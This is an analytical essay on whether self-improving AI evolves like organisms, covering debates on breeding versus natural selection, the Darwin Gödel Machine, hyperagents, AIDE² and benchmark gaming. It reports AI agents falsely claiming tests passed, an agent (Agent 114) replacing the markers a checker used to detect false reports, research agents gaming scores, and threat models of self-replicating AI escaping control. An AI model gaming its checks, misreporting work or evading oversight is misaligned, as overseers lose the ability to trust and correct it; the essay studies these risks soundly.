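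A common reassurance, which Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun offered in 2019, is that AI need not want to dominate anyone, because it does not come from natural selection. This reassurance fails if Hendrycks is right that AI does come from natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can satisfy Lewontin's principles but deny that selfishness follows. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which arranges evolving populations along several dimensions. Two of these are how faithfully offspring copy their parents and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A third is how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in an organism tend to make small differences to its success. Typical cases of natural selection score well on all of these. Marginal cases satisfy Lewontin's principles only weakly or lack one of the usual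 ingredients. Empires, for example, grow and shrink at different rates but have no clear acts of reproduction.

AI development differs from the typical cases in several ways. Developers borrow ideas from competing systems, so lineages merge instead of only branching. They make large changes as well as small ones. The most important difference for Boudry and Friederich is that intelligent agents choose which systems to keep. They object that Hendrycks changes what he means by selection, starting from Lewontin's broad definition, which covers breeding, but basing his conclusion on what blind selection has done in the wild. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that traits can spread under either kind of selection, but which traits spread depends greatly on the kind.

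Dogs are their main example. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, killing aggressive individuals or keeping them from breeding. This process has variation, heredity and selection, yet it favors the opposite of selfishness. Other breeders have selected fighting dogs for viciousness, which shows that the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. An army could breed AI systems to be lethal, and they would be domesticated in the technical sense but not safe.

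One objection is that an AI system might understand how people are selecting it and hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system must already be selfish to do this, so the objection is circular. Their reply works against the case of a system that schemes to protect its own interests. It works less well against the kind of deception in Harris's model, where selection favors whatever misleads the evaluators and the system needs no prior wish to survive. Darwin's unconscious selection raises a similar difficulty, because breeders who decide which animals reproduce can still end up with traits they never chose.

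### The exchange in *PNAS*

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) in April 2026. The paper, by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and people lack that control. Boudry agrees that the ecosystem scenario is dangerous but disagrees with the three about how near it is and how much safety breeding provides.

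Müller and colleagues argue that breeding animals has been safe because breeders selected for traits such as milk or meat that did not affect people's ability to control the animals. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favors whatever gets around it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 self-copying programs are hard to detect, and that a security system deletes half of those and 99% of the rest. About 5 hard-to-detect programs and 10 others survive, so the hard-to-detect share rises from 1% to a third in one round. Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI must be centralized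 and complete.

Boudry objected that intelligence does not bring a desire to escape, and pointed to chess programs, which developers have selected for playing strength for decades and which are no harder to control now that they beat every grandmaster. The example shows that a system can become more capable without becoming less obedient. But it is weak evidence about agents that write code and run commands, because a chess program can only choose chess moves. Dogs are a better example for Boudry. Breeders selected them for obedience, which does affect control, so animal breeding was not limited to harmless features.

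Müller and colleagues also argued that nobody controls AI centrally. People can download many models and modify them cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the breeds of dog, and this variety of tastes makes it less likely that every lineage will develop in the same direction. If criminals select AI for fraud, the harm comes from what the criminals want and not from blind selection. Boudry's reply preserves the distinction between breeding and natural selection, but it doesn't show that AI will be safe.

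Müller and colleagues present the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI development is gradually becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry calls it breeding, because people set the benchmarks, which largely determine which agents reproduce. Boudry is right about who controls reproduction, because people set the odds that each agent is chosen as a parent, even though the choice itself is partly random.

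A shorter version of these objections appeared in *PNAS*. In their July response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will be able to test complex AI only by its outward behavior, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would go undetected in about 98% of 200-task tests, the longest that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses.

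In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders could do no better. For millennia they selected dogs by appearance and behavior without knowing anything about genes or embryos. Boudry grants that the method has risks, and the comparison shows that breeders can get the traits they want without understanding the mechanism. But one badly bred dog can harm only a few people. Whether outward tests are good enough depends on how much damage a single missed failure could do, so the comparison with dogs can't settle whether they are good enough for AI.

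Boudry also argues that a deployed chatbot's deceptions differ from deception in nature because their success has no effect on the chatbot's future copies. That is plausible for a chatbot answering questions. But in a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's score affects how often the search builds new agents from it, so a trick that raised the score would spread.

Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without authorization as evidence that the danger is close, though they say this copying is not yet a result of evolution. Copying alone doesn't make a system independent. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine use models that companies run on their servers, so a runaway copy would stop working if the company cut it off. A copy that carried a downloaded model with it wouldn't have this weakness. Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually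 and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree more on policy than on how close the danger is.

A third contribution asks how a regulator could tell one scenario from the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a system for five properties:

- it can create copies or new instances of itself
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
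- it has some way of varying them
- something rewards certain variants over others
- it has access to an environment, such as a web browser or cloud computers

They would also require developers to keep lineage records, and would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has most of these properties, at least inside its sandbox. Its archive is the kind of lineage record Rana and Singh want. The five properties therefore show that a system can evolve, but not who controls its evolution. The bans on unsupervised deployment and on acquiring computers come closer to addressing that question. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but they don't say how much of each property would be too much.

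### Agents that edit their own improvement procedure

Boudry and Friederich allow for AI systems that plan their own evolution, which would be neither breeding nor blind selection. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can do little of this planning, because a separate model with fixed instructions decides what each agent should improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part solves tasks and the other rewrites the whole program, including itself.

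Some agents used this freedom to write code that tracked scores across generations, and others built a memory for conclusions and plans. To test whether the rewriting part had improved, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing papers and training simulated robots, and gave them 50 iterations on a new problem, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics. Transferring only the evolved rewriting part raised accuracy by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, while transferring only the evolved task-solving part raised it by 0.10. The agents' ability to improve programs carried over to the new problem, but most of what they had learned about the old tasks did not.

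People still controlled reproduction. In the main experiments, a fixed formula chose parents by their performance and number of working children, much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues also fixed the tasks, scoring, foundation models and number of iterations. They kept the formula fixed to isolate the effect of the agents' other edits, but report preliminary work on letting the system improve how it chooses parents. They add that fixing the outer parts of the search makes it safer and more stable but limits how far the system can change itself.

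The agents gained some influence over inheritance. The formula still determines the parent, but the rewriting part can consult the whole archive, so a child can also take ideas from agents that are not its ancestors. In one stored note, an agent compares generation 55, which judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, with generation 64, which was better balanced, and proposes combining their strengths.

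AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, divides control differently, using two nested searches (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). In the inner search, a research agent works on a task by writing many candidate programs and deciding which to develop further. In the outer search, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. A rewrite replaces the current research agent only if it scores higher on data that the research agent never sees.

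In eight days the outer search tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Several of the changes concerned selection. The first research agent always developed its highest-scoring candidate program. The last one spreads its effort over five strategies, and every five steps it develops the best candidate so far under a different strategy.

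The agents had therefore taken over the choice among candidate programs, but not the choice among agents. If $g(a)$ is the grade of agent $a$, the outer search always builds on

$$a_k^*=\underset{a\in a_{\le k}}{\arg\max}\; g(a)$$

which is simply the best agent among all those tried up to step $k$. People wrote that rule and fixed the tasks, the models and the spending limit for each task.

People had also built the agent that proposed the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then gave that job to one of the research agents that the search had discovered. Over three runs of 50 steps each, the average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. They call the comparison inconclusive because the runs varied and three are too few. The discovered agent could still only propose rewrites, and the fixed rule determined which to keep.

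The agents were not fully isolated from the test that decides which of them reproduce. One task's scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final research agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. The patch repaired a real fault, but it also means that an agent's edit had affected part of the test.

### Deciding whether a training run starts

All these agents depend on foundation models, and companies decide when to train new models. The developers of a model like GPT-4 decide whether to build a successor, and whether to launch, change or abandon it. As Boudry and Friederich point out, the model does not produce its successor by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

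A company can delay a training run, as a breeder can delay a mating, but a wild population can't delay its next generation. The decision to train a new model also affects future agents' abilities more than the choice of any single parent in an archive, because a better foundation model can improve agents more than many rounds of editing the code around an older one.

But each company controls only its own models, and a competitor can go ahead with a training run that another company postpones. Each breeder can fully control one lineage while nobody controls the field as a whole, which is why Müller and colleagues call for central control.

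### Consequences for the escape and drives inferences

According to the escape inference, agents in an open-ended search should outgrow their benchmark, as evolution has kept innovating without an objective. But in the three systems, the agents cannot rewrite the rule that makes a test score count toward reproduction. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine might develop an ability that the benchmark does not measure. The agent would stay in the archive, and the program might pick it as a parent, but the new ability would not improve its chances of being picked.

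Human control alone does not cause this problem. On Picbreeder, people chose every parent, but the pictures still developed in directions nobody had planned because users could follow whatever interested them. The obstacle for the agents is the fixed score that people built into the choice of parents. If people replaced the benchmark or let the agents edit the selection rule, the agents could still outgrow it. Evolution's record gives no reason to expect them to outgrow the benchmark while the rule stays the same.

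The inference that self-improving AI will develop selfish drives is weaker still. Securing food, safety and mates directly increases the number of descendants a wild animal leaves. An agent in the archive needs no food, does not die and cannot add copies of itself to the archive. Seizing resources or resisting shutdown would give it more children only if that raised its test score. The selfishness of animals produced by natural selection is therefore no reason to expect selfish AI when people control reproduction.

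Selection can still improve or worsen traits that nobody is selecting for. In AIDE², the share of cases in which the research agents gamed their measured score on a separate set of programming tasks fell from 55% to 32%, although the grade never measured gaming. A search that rewarded different skills might have raised that share. Anyone who expects breeding to produce self-serving AI has to show that such AI would score well on the tests people use, or that self-serving behavior would accompany a trait that does. The biological argument would apply again to AI that reproduced outside human control, because AI that copied itself and avoided deletion would then leave more descendants.

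## Where new variants come from

Mutations aren't aimed at improvement, so a pigeon breeder can choose which birds reproduce but has to wait for a mutation worth selecting. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each rewrite of an agent's code is an attempt to improve it. This difference could let AI improve much faster than organisms evolve, but only if edits that are meant to help usually do, and the evidence for that is mixed.

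### Blind variation

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described discovery as "blind variation and selective retention." Variation is blind when it is not biased toward what the organism or agent needs. To make this exact, take one possible change $m$ and two situations that differ only in whether $m$ would help. Variation is blind if, for every such change,

$$P(m \mid m \text{ would help}) = P(m \mid m \text{ would not help})$$

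In directed variation, someone or something proposes a change, expecting it to help. That expectation can be wrong, so directed variation doesn't always favor useful changes.

The equation compares the same change in two situations, so it allows some changes to be far more common than others. Similarly, a loaded die that lands on six half the time is not uniformly random, but its odds can still be independent of which number the players bet on.

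Mutation produces some variants more often than others. Some DNA letters mutate into one another more readily than others, and the way an organism develops limits what a mutation can do to its body. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) points out that some changes in limb shape or wing pattern may arise readily while others do not. If a single mutation can lengthen all four of a wolf's legs, wolves with four long legs will turn up more often than wolves with one. But that mutation is equally likely whether long legs would be useful or useless to the wolf.

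In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful, using the bacterium *E. coli* and a virus that kills it. Some bacteria survive the virus and pass their resistance on. Either the virus causes resistance in a few of the bacteria exposed to it, or a few bacteria are already resistant and the virus kills the rest.

Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, explain how Luria and Delbrück could test whether bacteria become resistant to a virus through mutations during growth or because the virus causes resistance. The test was to grow many small cultures and add the virus only at the end. Suppose a culture grows from one cell and doubles ten times. A mutation in one cell after the second doubling leaves 256 resistant cells, while one after the eighth leaves only 4. So if mutations arise during growth, most cultures should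 have few resistant cells or none, and an occasional culture should have hundreds. If the virus causes the resistance, every cell has the same small chance of acquiring it, so the cultures should all have similar numbers.

The number of resistant bacteria varied much more among small cultures, where the variance ranged from 40.8 to 3,498, than among samples from one large culture, where it ranged from 3.8 to 27. The mutations had therefore arisen before the bacteria were exposed to the virus.

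Luria and Delbrück were right to claim this only for their own strain and virus. By one estimate, about half of bacteria have a defense called CRISPR-Cas, which stores pieces of a virus's DNA and uses them to recognize that virus later. Descendants inherit the stored pieces, so meeting a virus causes a heritable change that protects against the same virus, and this variation is not blind. The strain in the 1943 experiment lacked a working CRISPR-Cas system, and Greenspan and Kukan note that the results would have been less clear with a strain that had one.

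Another apparent exception looks more like ordinary mutation. Some biologists had argued that starvation makes the bacterium *Acinetobacter baylyi* duplicate genes it needs. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* describes three tests of this idea, including one like Luria and Delbrück's. All three suggest that the duplications arose before the bacteria starved.

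### What intent adds

Unlike mutation, the foundation models behind self-improving agents can draw on tested ideas. They learned from a vast amount of human writing and code, so they can propose changes that programmers have already found useful elsewhere. The Darwin Gödel Machine's more precise editing tools, for example, did what text editors had done for decades.

But variation can be biased toward useful changes without intent, as it is in bacteria with CRISPR-Cas. Selection also acts on what a change does, whatever the reason for it, so an edit that was meant to help but breaks the agent is no better than a harmful mutation. Intent adds something further only if it tailors changes to the problem at hand, so that a new kind of failure leads to a new kind of repair.

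Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, tested this on the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs with a method modeled on Luria and Delbrück's. The program usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random and shows it to o1, the model that proposes the edit. If the diagnosis shapes the edit, the child should solve that task more often than it solves the parent's other failures. For one edit, the advantage is

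$$d = Y(e) - \bar{Y}(\mathcal{F}\setminus\{e\})$$

where $Y(e)$ is 1 if the child solves the task $e$ that o1 saw and 0 if it doesn't, and the second term is the share of the parent's other failures that the child solves. A child that solves the chosen task and a tenth of the others has an advantage of 0.9.

Across 145 edits, there was no sign that children were more likely to solve the task o1 had seen than their parents' other failed tasks. Twelve children solved the task o1 had seen, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for those tasks and 11.6% for the parents' other failures. This difference may be due to chance, but the test would have detected a true advantage of 8 percentage points about 90% of the time.

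This is less surprising given the instructions, because Zhang and colleagues asked o1 for a general improvement, and the agent that wrote the code never saw the failed task. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines. An edit that helps equally with every failure can still be valuable even though its advantage is zero.

On average, though, the edits weren't very valuable either. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6, and the average gain was 1.1 percentage points. A simulation by He replaced the real edits with ones whose effects averaged zero, but kept the measured spread of the real effects and the program's rules for choosing parents. The best simulated agent reached a median score of 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. The real edits may still have been better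 than neutral, but selection could have produced the whole rise in scores even if edits didn't help on average.

When agents edited themselves, about half of their attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, compared with 33% for the fixed original editor. The original editor's success rate fell from 42% in the first half of its run to 23% in the second, presumably because its descendants had become harder for it to edit. He found no evidence that higher-scoring agents made edits that raised scores more, so self-improvement in this system may have come mainly from producing fewer broken agents.

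Under other conditions, edits can target a particular failure. In a separate experiment, the small model Qwen3-4B rewrote its own instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. The revised instructions corrected the answer to that question 52% of the time and corrected other failures 27% of the time. They also made 31% of the right answers wrong, which lowered the overall score by 19 percentage points. Many revisions had changed the line that set the length and format of the answers. When a second experiment prevented the model from changing that line, the revisions made only 5% to 7% of right answers wrong.

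The model's diagnoses were often wrong. Some of the instructions contained a deliberately planted faulty rule to write counts as words, so the model answered "five" where the scoring program required "5." In 6 of 12 cases, the model's diagnosis was that it had failed to follow the rule, although it had followed it exactly. None of the 12 revisions solved the problem. Trying to repair a fault helps only if the diagnosis is right and the repair doesn't damage something else.

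### Three speeds of adaptation

Lo and Zhao calculate how much faster adaptation could be if new variants reliably helped. In the main example of their two-action model, the probability that the first action succeeds suddenly rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and so does the best share of individuals to choose that action. One individual in 10,000 already chooses the first action 60% of the time, and the rest still choose it 40% of the time.

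Growth regret is their name for the growth lost by not behaving optimally. For those who haven't adapted, it is

$$\Delta = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.081$$

per generation. When behavior $f$ is close to the optimum $p$, regret is roughly $(f-p)^2/2p(1-p)$, so halving the distance to the optimum cuts regret to a quarter. Each kind of population has a long-run rate $\kappa$, and regret eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\kappa}$ per generation.

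**Darwinian.** The population improves only as the adapted lineage outgrows the other one. Its growth advantage is $\Delta$, and because regret depends on the square of the distance, the rate (Theorem 1) is

$$\kappa_D = 2\Delta$$

**Lamarckian.** Inherited learning closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the remaining gap in each generation. With $\lambda = 0.10$, behavior moves from 0.40 to 0.42, then to 0.438, and so on. The distance shrinks by a factor of $1-\lambda$ each time, so the rate (Theorem 2) is

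$$\kappa_L = -2\ln(1-\lambda)$$

**Agent-directed.** Before learning, each agent generates $n$ variants of itself. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, anywhere from zero up to a maximum $\rho$, and an evaluator keeps the best. If $U^*$ is the largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, the rate (Theorem 3) is

$$\kappa_A = \kappa_L + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln(1-\rho U^*)\right]$$

In the example, agents generate one variant per generation, and $\rho$ is 0.5, so a variant closes a quarter of the gap on average.

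| Population | Long-run rate | Generations to cut regret to 1% | Generations to cut regret to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 0.162 | about 145 | about 160 |
| Lamarckian | 0.211 | about 22 | about 33 |
| Agent-directed | 0.824 | about 6.2 | about 9.0 |

The Darwinian population takes more than six times as long as the Lamarckian one to reach 1%, although its long-run rate is only about a quarter lower. Most of the delay occurs because the adapted lineage starts out rare and has to become common before it affects the average. Lo and Zhao's approximation for this wait, $\ln(10{,}000)/\Delta$, gives about 114 generations. The Darwinian population then needs only 15 generations to go from 1% to 0.1%, compared with 11 for the Lamarckian one. The other two populations don't have this delay because every member can improve.

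The ranking also depends on how well individuals learn. Theorem 4 guarantees the ranking only if $\lambda$ exceeds $1-e^{-\Delta}$, which is 0.078 in this example. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, the Lamarckian rate drops to 0.103, below the Darwinian 0.162. The Lamarckian population would still reach the 1% target first, in about 45 generations, because it avoids the long wait. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, it needs 223 generations and is slower by both measures.

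Agent-directed adaptation is still the fastest when $\lambda$ is 0.05 if a variant can close up to half the gap. If a variant could close at most 5% of the gap, the agent-directed rate would be 0.153, and the Darwinian population would have the highest long-run rate of the three.

### What the model leaves out

Lo and Zhao assume that every variant an agent generates moves toward the optimum by a random distance. If half of the variants moved the wrong way and the evaluator rejected them, search would add 0.307 to the rate instead of 0.614. The total would be 0.518, still about three times the Darwinian rate. Agents can therefore generate many bad variants and still improve quickly if the evaluator rejects them. Lo and Zhao also show that an evaluator with the wrong target would lead agents to the wrong behavior.

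The Darwinian population has the opposite limitation, because the model gives it no mutation. If nobody had the best behavior at the start, the population would never adapt. Its 145 generations are the time selection takes to spread a good variant that already exists, and don't include the time blind mutation would take to produce one. The model therefore compares a process with no new variation to one whose new variation always helps, and most real processes are somewhere in between.

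### Edits that fail and edits that repeat

Current models still make many harmful edits. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI systems, including versions of Claude 5 and GPT-5.6, four hours to improve the main algorithm in each of ten machine-learning projects. Of 290 attempts at different levels of reasoning effort, 124 (43%) left the project worse, including 19 that produced nothing usable. The average score was 0.166, on a scale where 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1.0 is the best possible result.

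Many agents also avoided the hard part of the problem, which was changing how the model learns. Of the 263 submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 changed only how the training run was organized, such as its length or settings. Submissions that changed how the model learns scored 0.226 on average, against 0.126 for the others, although the stronger systems were also more likely to attempt such changes. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of submissions that changed how the model learns from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

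A few of the successes were large jumps that blind variation would be unlikely to make. In one project, a model was learning to solve puzzles by trial and error. Some agents instead generated many puzzle boards, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to copy those moves, which produced a perfect score. Changing the original program one random line at a time would produce a great many broken programs before reaching that method.

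Models can also write very similar variants. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a model to mutate a small program that steers a character around a grid, then to mutate the result, repeating this for 300 steps. They kept every valid mutation, so selection played no part. They compared the programs' structures, ignoring details such as whether the character turned left or right. Half of the model's 150 chains contained about ten distinct structures or fewer, while chains of random mutations averaged 143. In 87% of the model's chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a structure that had already appeared. One chain soon began alternating between two programs.

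The results varied greatly with the wording of the request. When Gurkan and colleagues asked for "exploratory modifications," the chains averaged 140 structures, nearly as many as random mutation produced. When they asked for "a small mutation," the average was 1.7. Some repetition is expected in that case, since a small mutation should leave most of a program unchanged, but requests with similar meanings also gave very different results. Counts also varied by model, from one structure for Claude Sonnet 4 to 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on.

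These programs came from a tiny artificial language, and programs with the same structure can still behave differently. Selection might also move an AI model away from its usual outputs. Still, the experiment shows a drawback of directed variation that Lo and Zhao's model can't represent, because its variants differ only in how far they move along a single line. If an AI model keeps proposing the same few ideas, generating a hundred variants instead of ten may add very little. Most blind mutations fail, but they aren't biased against unfamiliar solutions.

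Most self-improving agents edit themselves after looking at a single recent failure, which may be one source of repetition. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) addresses this by letting agents also compare their own attempts at several tasks, or compare their attempt at a task with another agent's.

### Can evolution improve its own variation?

A biologist might object that blind mutation is less crude than it sounds, because evolution can change which variants mutation produces. Biologists call a population's capacity to generate useful heritable variation its evolvability. The word has had several other meanings. *Early usage and meaning of evolvability* (Crother and Murray, 2019) traces it to the Scottish naturalist J. Arthur Thomson, who used it in 1931 to mean only that living things are able to evolve.

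A blind process can become better at producing variants that work, because the way an organism develops is partly inherited and can evolve too. Suppose that in one lineage of wolves a single mutation can lengthen all four legs, while in another each leg needs its own mutation. If long legs become useful, the first lineage will adapt much faster, even though its mutations are just as blind.

Watson and colleagues describe the dispute over whether natural selection improves evolvability systematically or only by accident. The conventional view is that selection cannot prepare a population for the future, because it favors what works now and can't favor a way of developing because it will be useful in an environment that no ancestor has met. But new environments often share features with earlier ones. Wolves whose ancestors repeatedly did better with longer or shorter legs may have come to develop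 in a way that lets leg length change easily, which would help them the next time leg length matters. Watson and colleagues compare this to learning, where practice on old examples helps with new ones that have a similar structure.

Agents can work on their evolvability deliberately. The hyperagents' skill at rewriting programs, for example, carried over to a new kind of problem. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that revises its own search procedure as it works. In seven of its runs, all the progress came after the agent began revising the procedure. On a circle-packing problem, the search made almost no progress for 17 attempts, then improved again after the agent began giving each new attempt the best arrangement so far. The timing suggests that the revisions helped, though the original procedure might also have succeeded if run for longer.

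Evolution and AI can both get better at producing useful variants, so evolvability separates them less sharply than the word "blind" suggests. An agent can make such improvements in anticipation of a problem, while natural selection has to build on what worked for earlier generations.

### Consequences for the pace inference

Evolution was slow partly because mutation is blind. A population may wait a long time for a useful mutation and then longer for it to spread. An AI agent can propose a useful change as soon as it understands a problem, and a good foundation model can supply an idea that people took decades to work out. The pace inference requires that whatever set the pace of evolution also operates in AI, and blind mutation does not. The billions of years that evolution needed are therefore no reason to expect AI to improve slowly.

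Lo and Zhao's example doesn't show how much faster AI will be. The agents in it need about 1/23 as many generations as the Darwinian population, but that number depends on how rare the adapted lineage is and assumes that variants never move the wrong way. Generations also differ in length. In the two weeks the Darwin Gödel Machine took to produce 80 agents, bacteria that divide every 20 minutes would go through about 1,000 generations.

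Forecasting how fast self-improving AI will progress requires measuring how often its edits work, how much they help and how much they differ from one another. These numbers can change whenever developers release a better foundation model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model's abilities limit their system, and a company can replace that model quickly. Nothing in the history of life replaced the source of mutations in every lineage at once, so the evolutionary record can't show how such a replacement would affect the pace of improvement.

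## What counts as success

Measuring how often an agent's edits work requires a definition of "work." The designers of self-improving agents define it with a benchmark, whereas nobody defines it in nature. The difference matters because a benchmark score can rise without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure.

### Scores and fitness

People choose a benchmark before the search begins, as a proxy for the ability they want. Zhang and colleagues wanted an agent that was good at programming, including at reprogramming itself. They tested agents on 200 old bugs that programmers had fixed long before, so they had no use for the fixes themselves. They state as a key assumption that a higher score indicates greater ability both at programming in general and at self-reprogramming.

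A wolf's fitness depends on where it lives, and on deer, disease and other wolves. All of these change, partly in response to the wolves. If wolves become faster, more of the slow deer die young and the next generation of deer is faster too. A wolf with legs as long as its grandmother's may then be too slow to catch enough deer.

*Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims, 2022) draws a similar contrast between the tasks that designers assign to AI and every organism's task of staying alive. An AI system could recognize threatening dogs 99% of the time and still do nothing to stop one from damaging it. Simulated evolution usually doesn't remove this difference, because designers still choose what counts as fitness.

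An agent games a benchmark if it raises its score in a way that defeats the benchmark's purpose. Fitness has no such purpose, so a wolf that leaves more descendants by stealing other wolves' kills is simply fitter.

Organisms also use stand-ins, though, and other organisms exploit them. A reed warbler feeds any chick that gapes at it from its nest, usually its own but sometimes a cuckoo. A warbler that raises a cuckoo leaves fewer descendants, so selection can favor warblers that recognize cuckoo eggs and throw them out. A search that uses only a benchmark has no second measure, like the warbler's number of descendants, to penalize a bad stand-in.

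Gaming is a risk of artificial selection in general, so breeders and laboratory scientists face it as well as designers of AI benchmarks. Chemists who evolve enzymes have a maxim, "you get what you screen for." They sometimes test enzymes on a substitute chemical that changes color, because color is easy to measure, and end up with an enzyme that works better only on the substitute.

### Selfish genes and cancer

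Some genes and cells spread at the expense of the body that carries them, which looks a lot like gaming. Some mice, for example, carry a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype. A male with one copy should pass it to half his offspring, but often passes it to 90% or more, because it disables the sperm that lack it. Some mice with two copies die before birth, and the males that survive are sterile.

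A gene that gets into more than half of its carriers' offspring can spread even if it greatly reduces the number of offspring. Suppose a rare gene gets into 90% of its carriers' offspring but reduces the number they have by 40%. Out of 100 offspring, an ordinary rare gene would get into 50. With this gene, the carriers have only 60 offspring, but 54 of them inherit it.

Cancer involves a similar conflict between cells and the body. A mutation that makes a cell divide when it shouldn't gives that cell more descendants than its neighbors, usually until the body dies and the cancer dies with it. One cancer in dogs spreads from dog to dog during mating and has outlived its original host by thousands of years.

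These cases count as gaming only if the goal was for the mouse or dog to reproduce. Natural selection has no such goal. The t haplotype has high fitness as a gene but lowers the mouse's fitness, and neither measure is a proxy for the other. The contrast between fitness and benchmark scores therefore holds, but we have to specify whose fitness we mean.

Such conflicts also limit how far biologists can describe an organism as having a goal. The philosopher Samir Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that this description makes sense only when an organism has unity of purpose, meaning its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal. An animal with cancer, for example, has partly lost that unity.

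### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of gaming in a separate run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the agents, worked from a very long log, it sometimes wrote out a tool's input and output as plain text without using the tool. In one log it reported that all its tests had passed, although it had run none. Zhang and colleagues set out to evolve agents that didn't make such false reports.

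The researchers had the agent's code put markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A model that imitated a tool's output would tend to copy the markers too, so a checking program looked for markers in the text the model itself had written. Each agent attempted three tasks. It earned up to one point per task for avoiding false reports and, if it made none, up to one more for using tools every time it called the model. The score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

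The run lasted 150 iterations. Agent 96 legitimately scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a reported result when no tool had produced it. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of edits, but it had not solved the problem. Its last edit replaced the markers with a different record format, despite instructions to leave them alone. The checking program relied on those markers to detect false reports, so it found no false reports.

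The edit looks like routine tidying, and a comment in the code describes it as a switch to a structured format. Nothing in it shows an intention to cheat, but an edit can be selected for its score without one. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and gaming was more frequent when they left the functions visible.

Agent 114 had the highest score in the archive. It counted as a failure only because it didn't do what Zhang and colleagues wanted, which the score did not measure.

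### Does selection maximize fitness?

If evolution had an objective, fitness would be the obvious candidate. In 1930 Ronald Fisher published the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which seems to show that selection always raises average fitness. Harris derives a version of it from an equation by George Price. For any trait $z$,

$$\Delta\bar{z}=\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar{w}},\,z\right)+\sum_n x_n^{\text{sel}}\,(z_n'-z_n)$$

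The left side is the change in the trait's average over one generation. The covariance term is the effect of selection, and it is positive if individuals with more of the trait are fitter. The sum is the effect of imperfect inheritance, where $x_n^{\text{sel}}$ is the share of type $n$ after selection, $z_n$ is that type's value of the trait, and $z_n'$ is the average value among its offspring.

Now let the trait be fitness itself and suppose that offspring inherit it perfectly. The sum disappears, which leaves Fisher's theorem:

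$$\Delta\bar{w}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}}$$

A variance is never negative, so average fitness can't fall. In the wolf example, 10% have a fitness of 1.2 and the rest have a fitness of 1. The variance is 0.0036 and average fitness is 1.02, so average fitness rises by 0.0036/1.02, or about 0.0035, in the first generation. It stops rising when every wolf has long legs, because the variance is then zero.

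The theorem doesn't hold when there is mutation. Suppose a mutation gives 5% of long-legged wolves' cubs short legs, and no mutation does the reverse. The population then settles at 70% long-legged wolves, with an average fitness of 1.14. If all the wolves had long legs at the start, average fitness would fall from 1.2 to 1.14, even though selection favored long legs in every generation. If the mutation affected at least one in six of these cubs, long legs would disappear.

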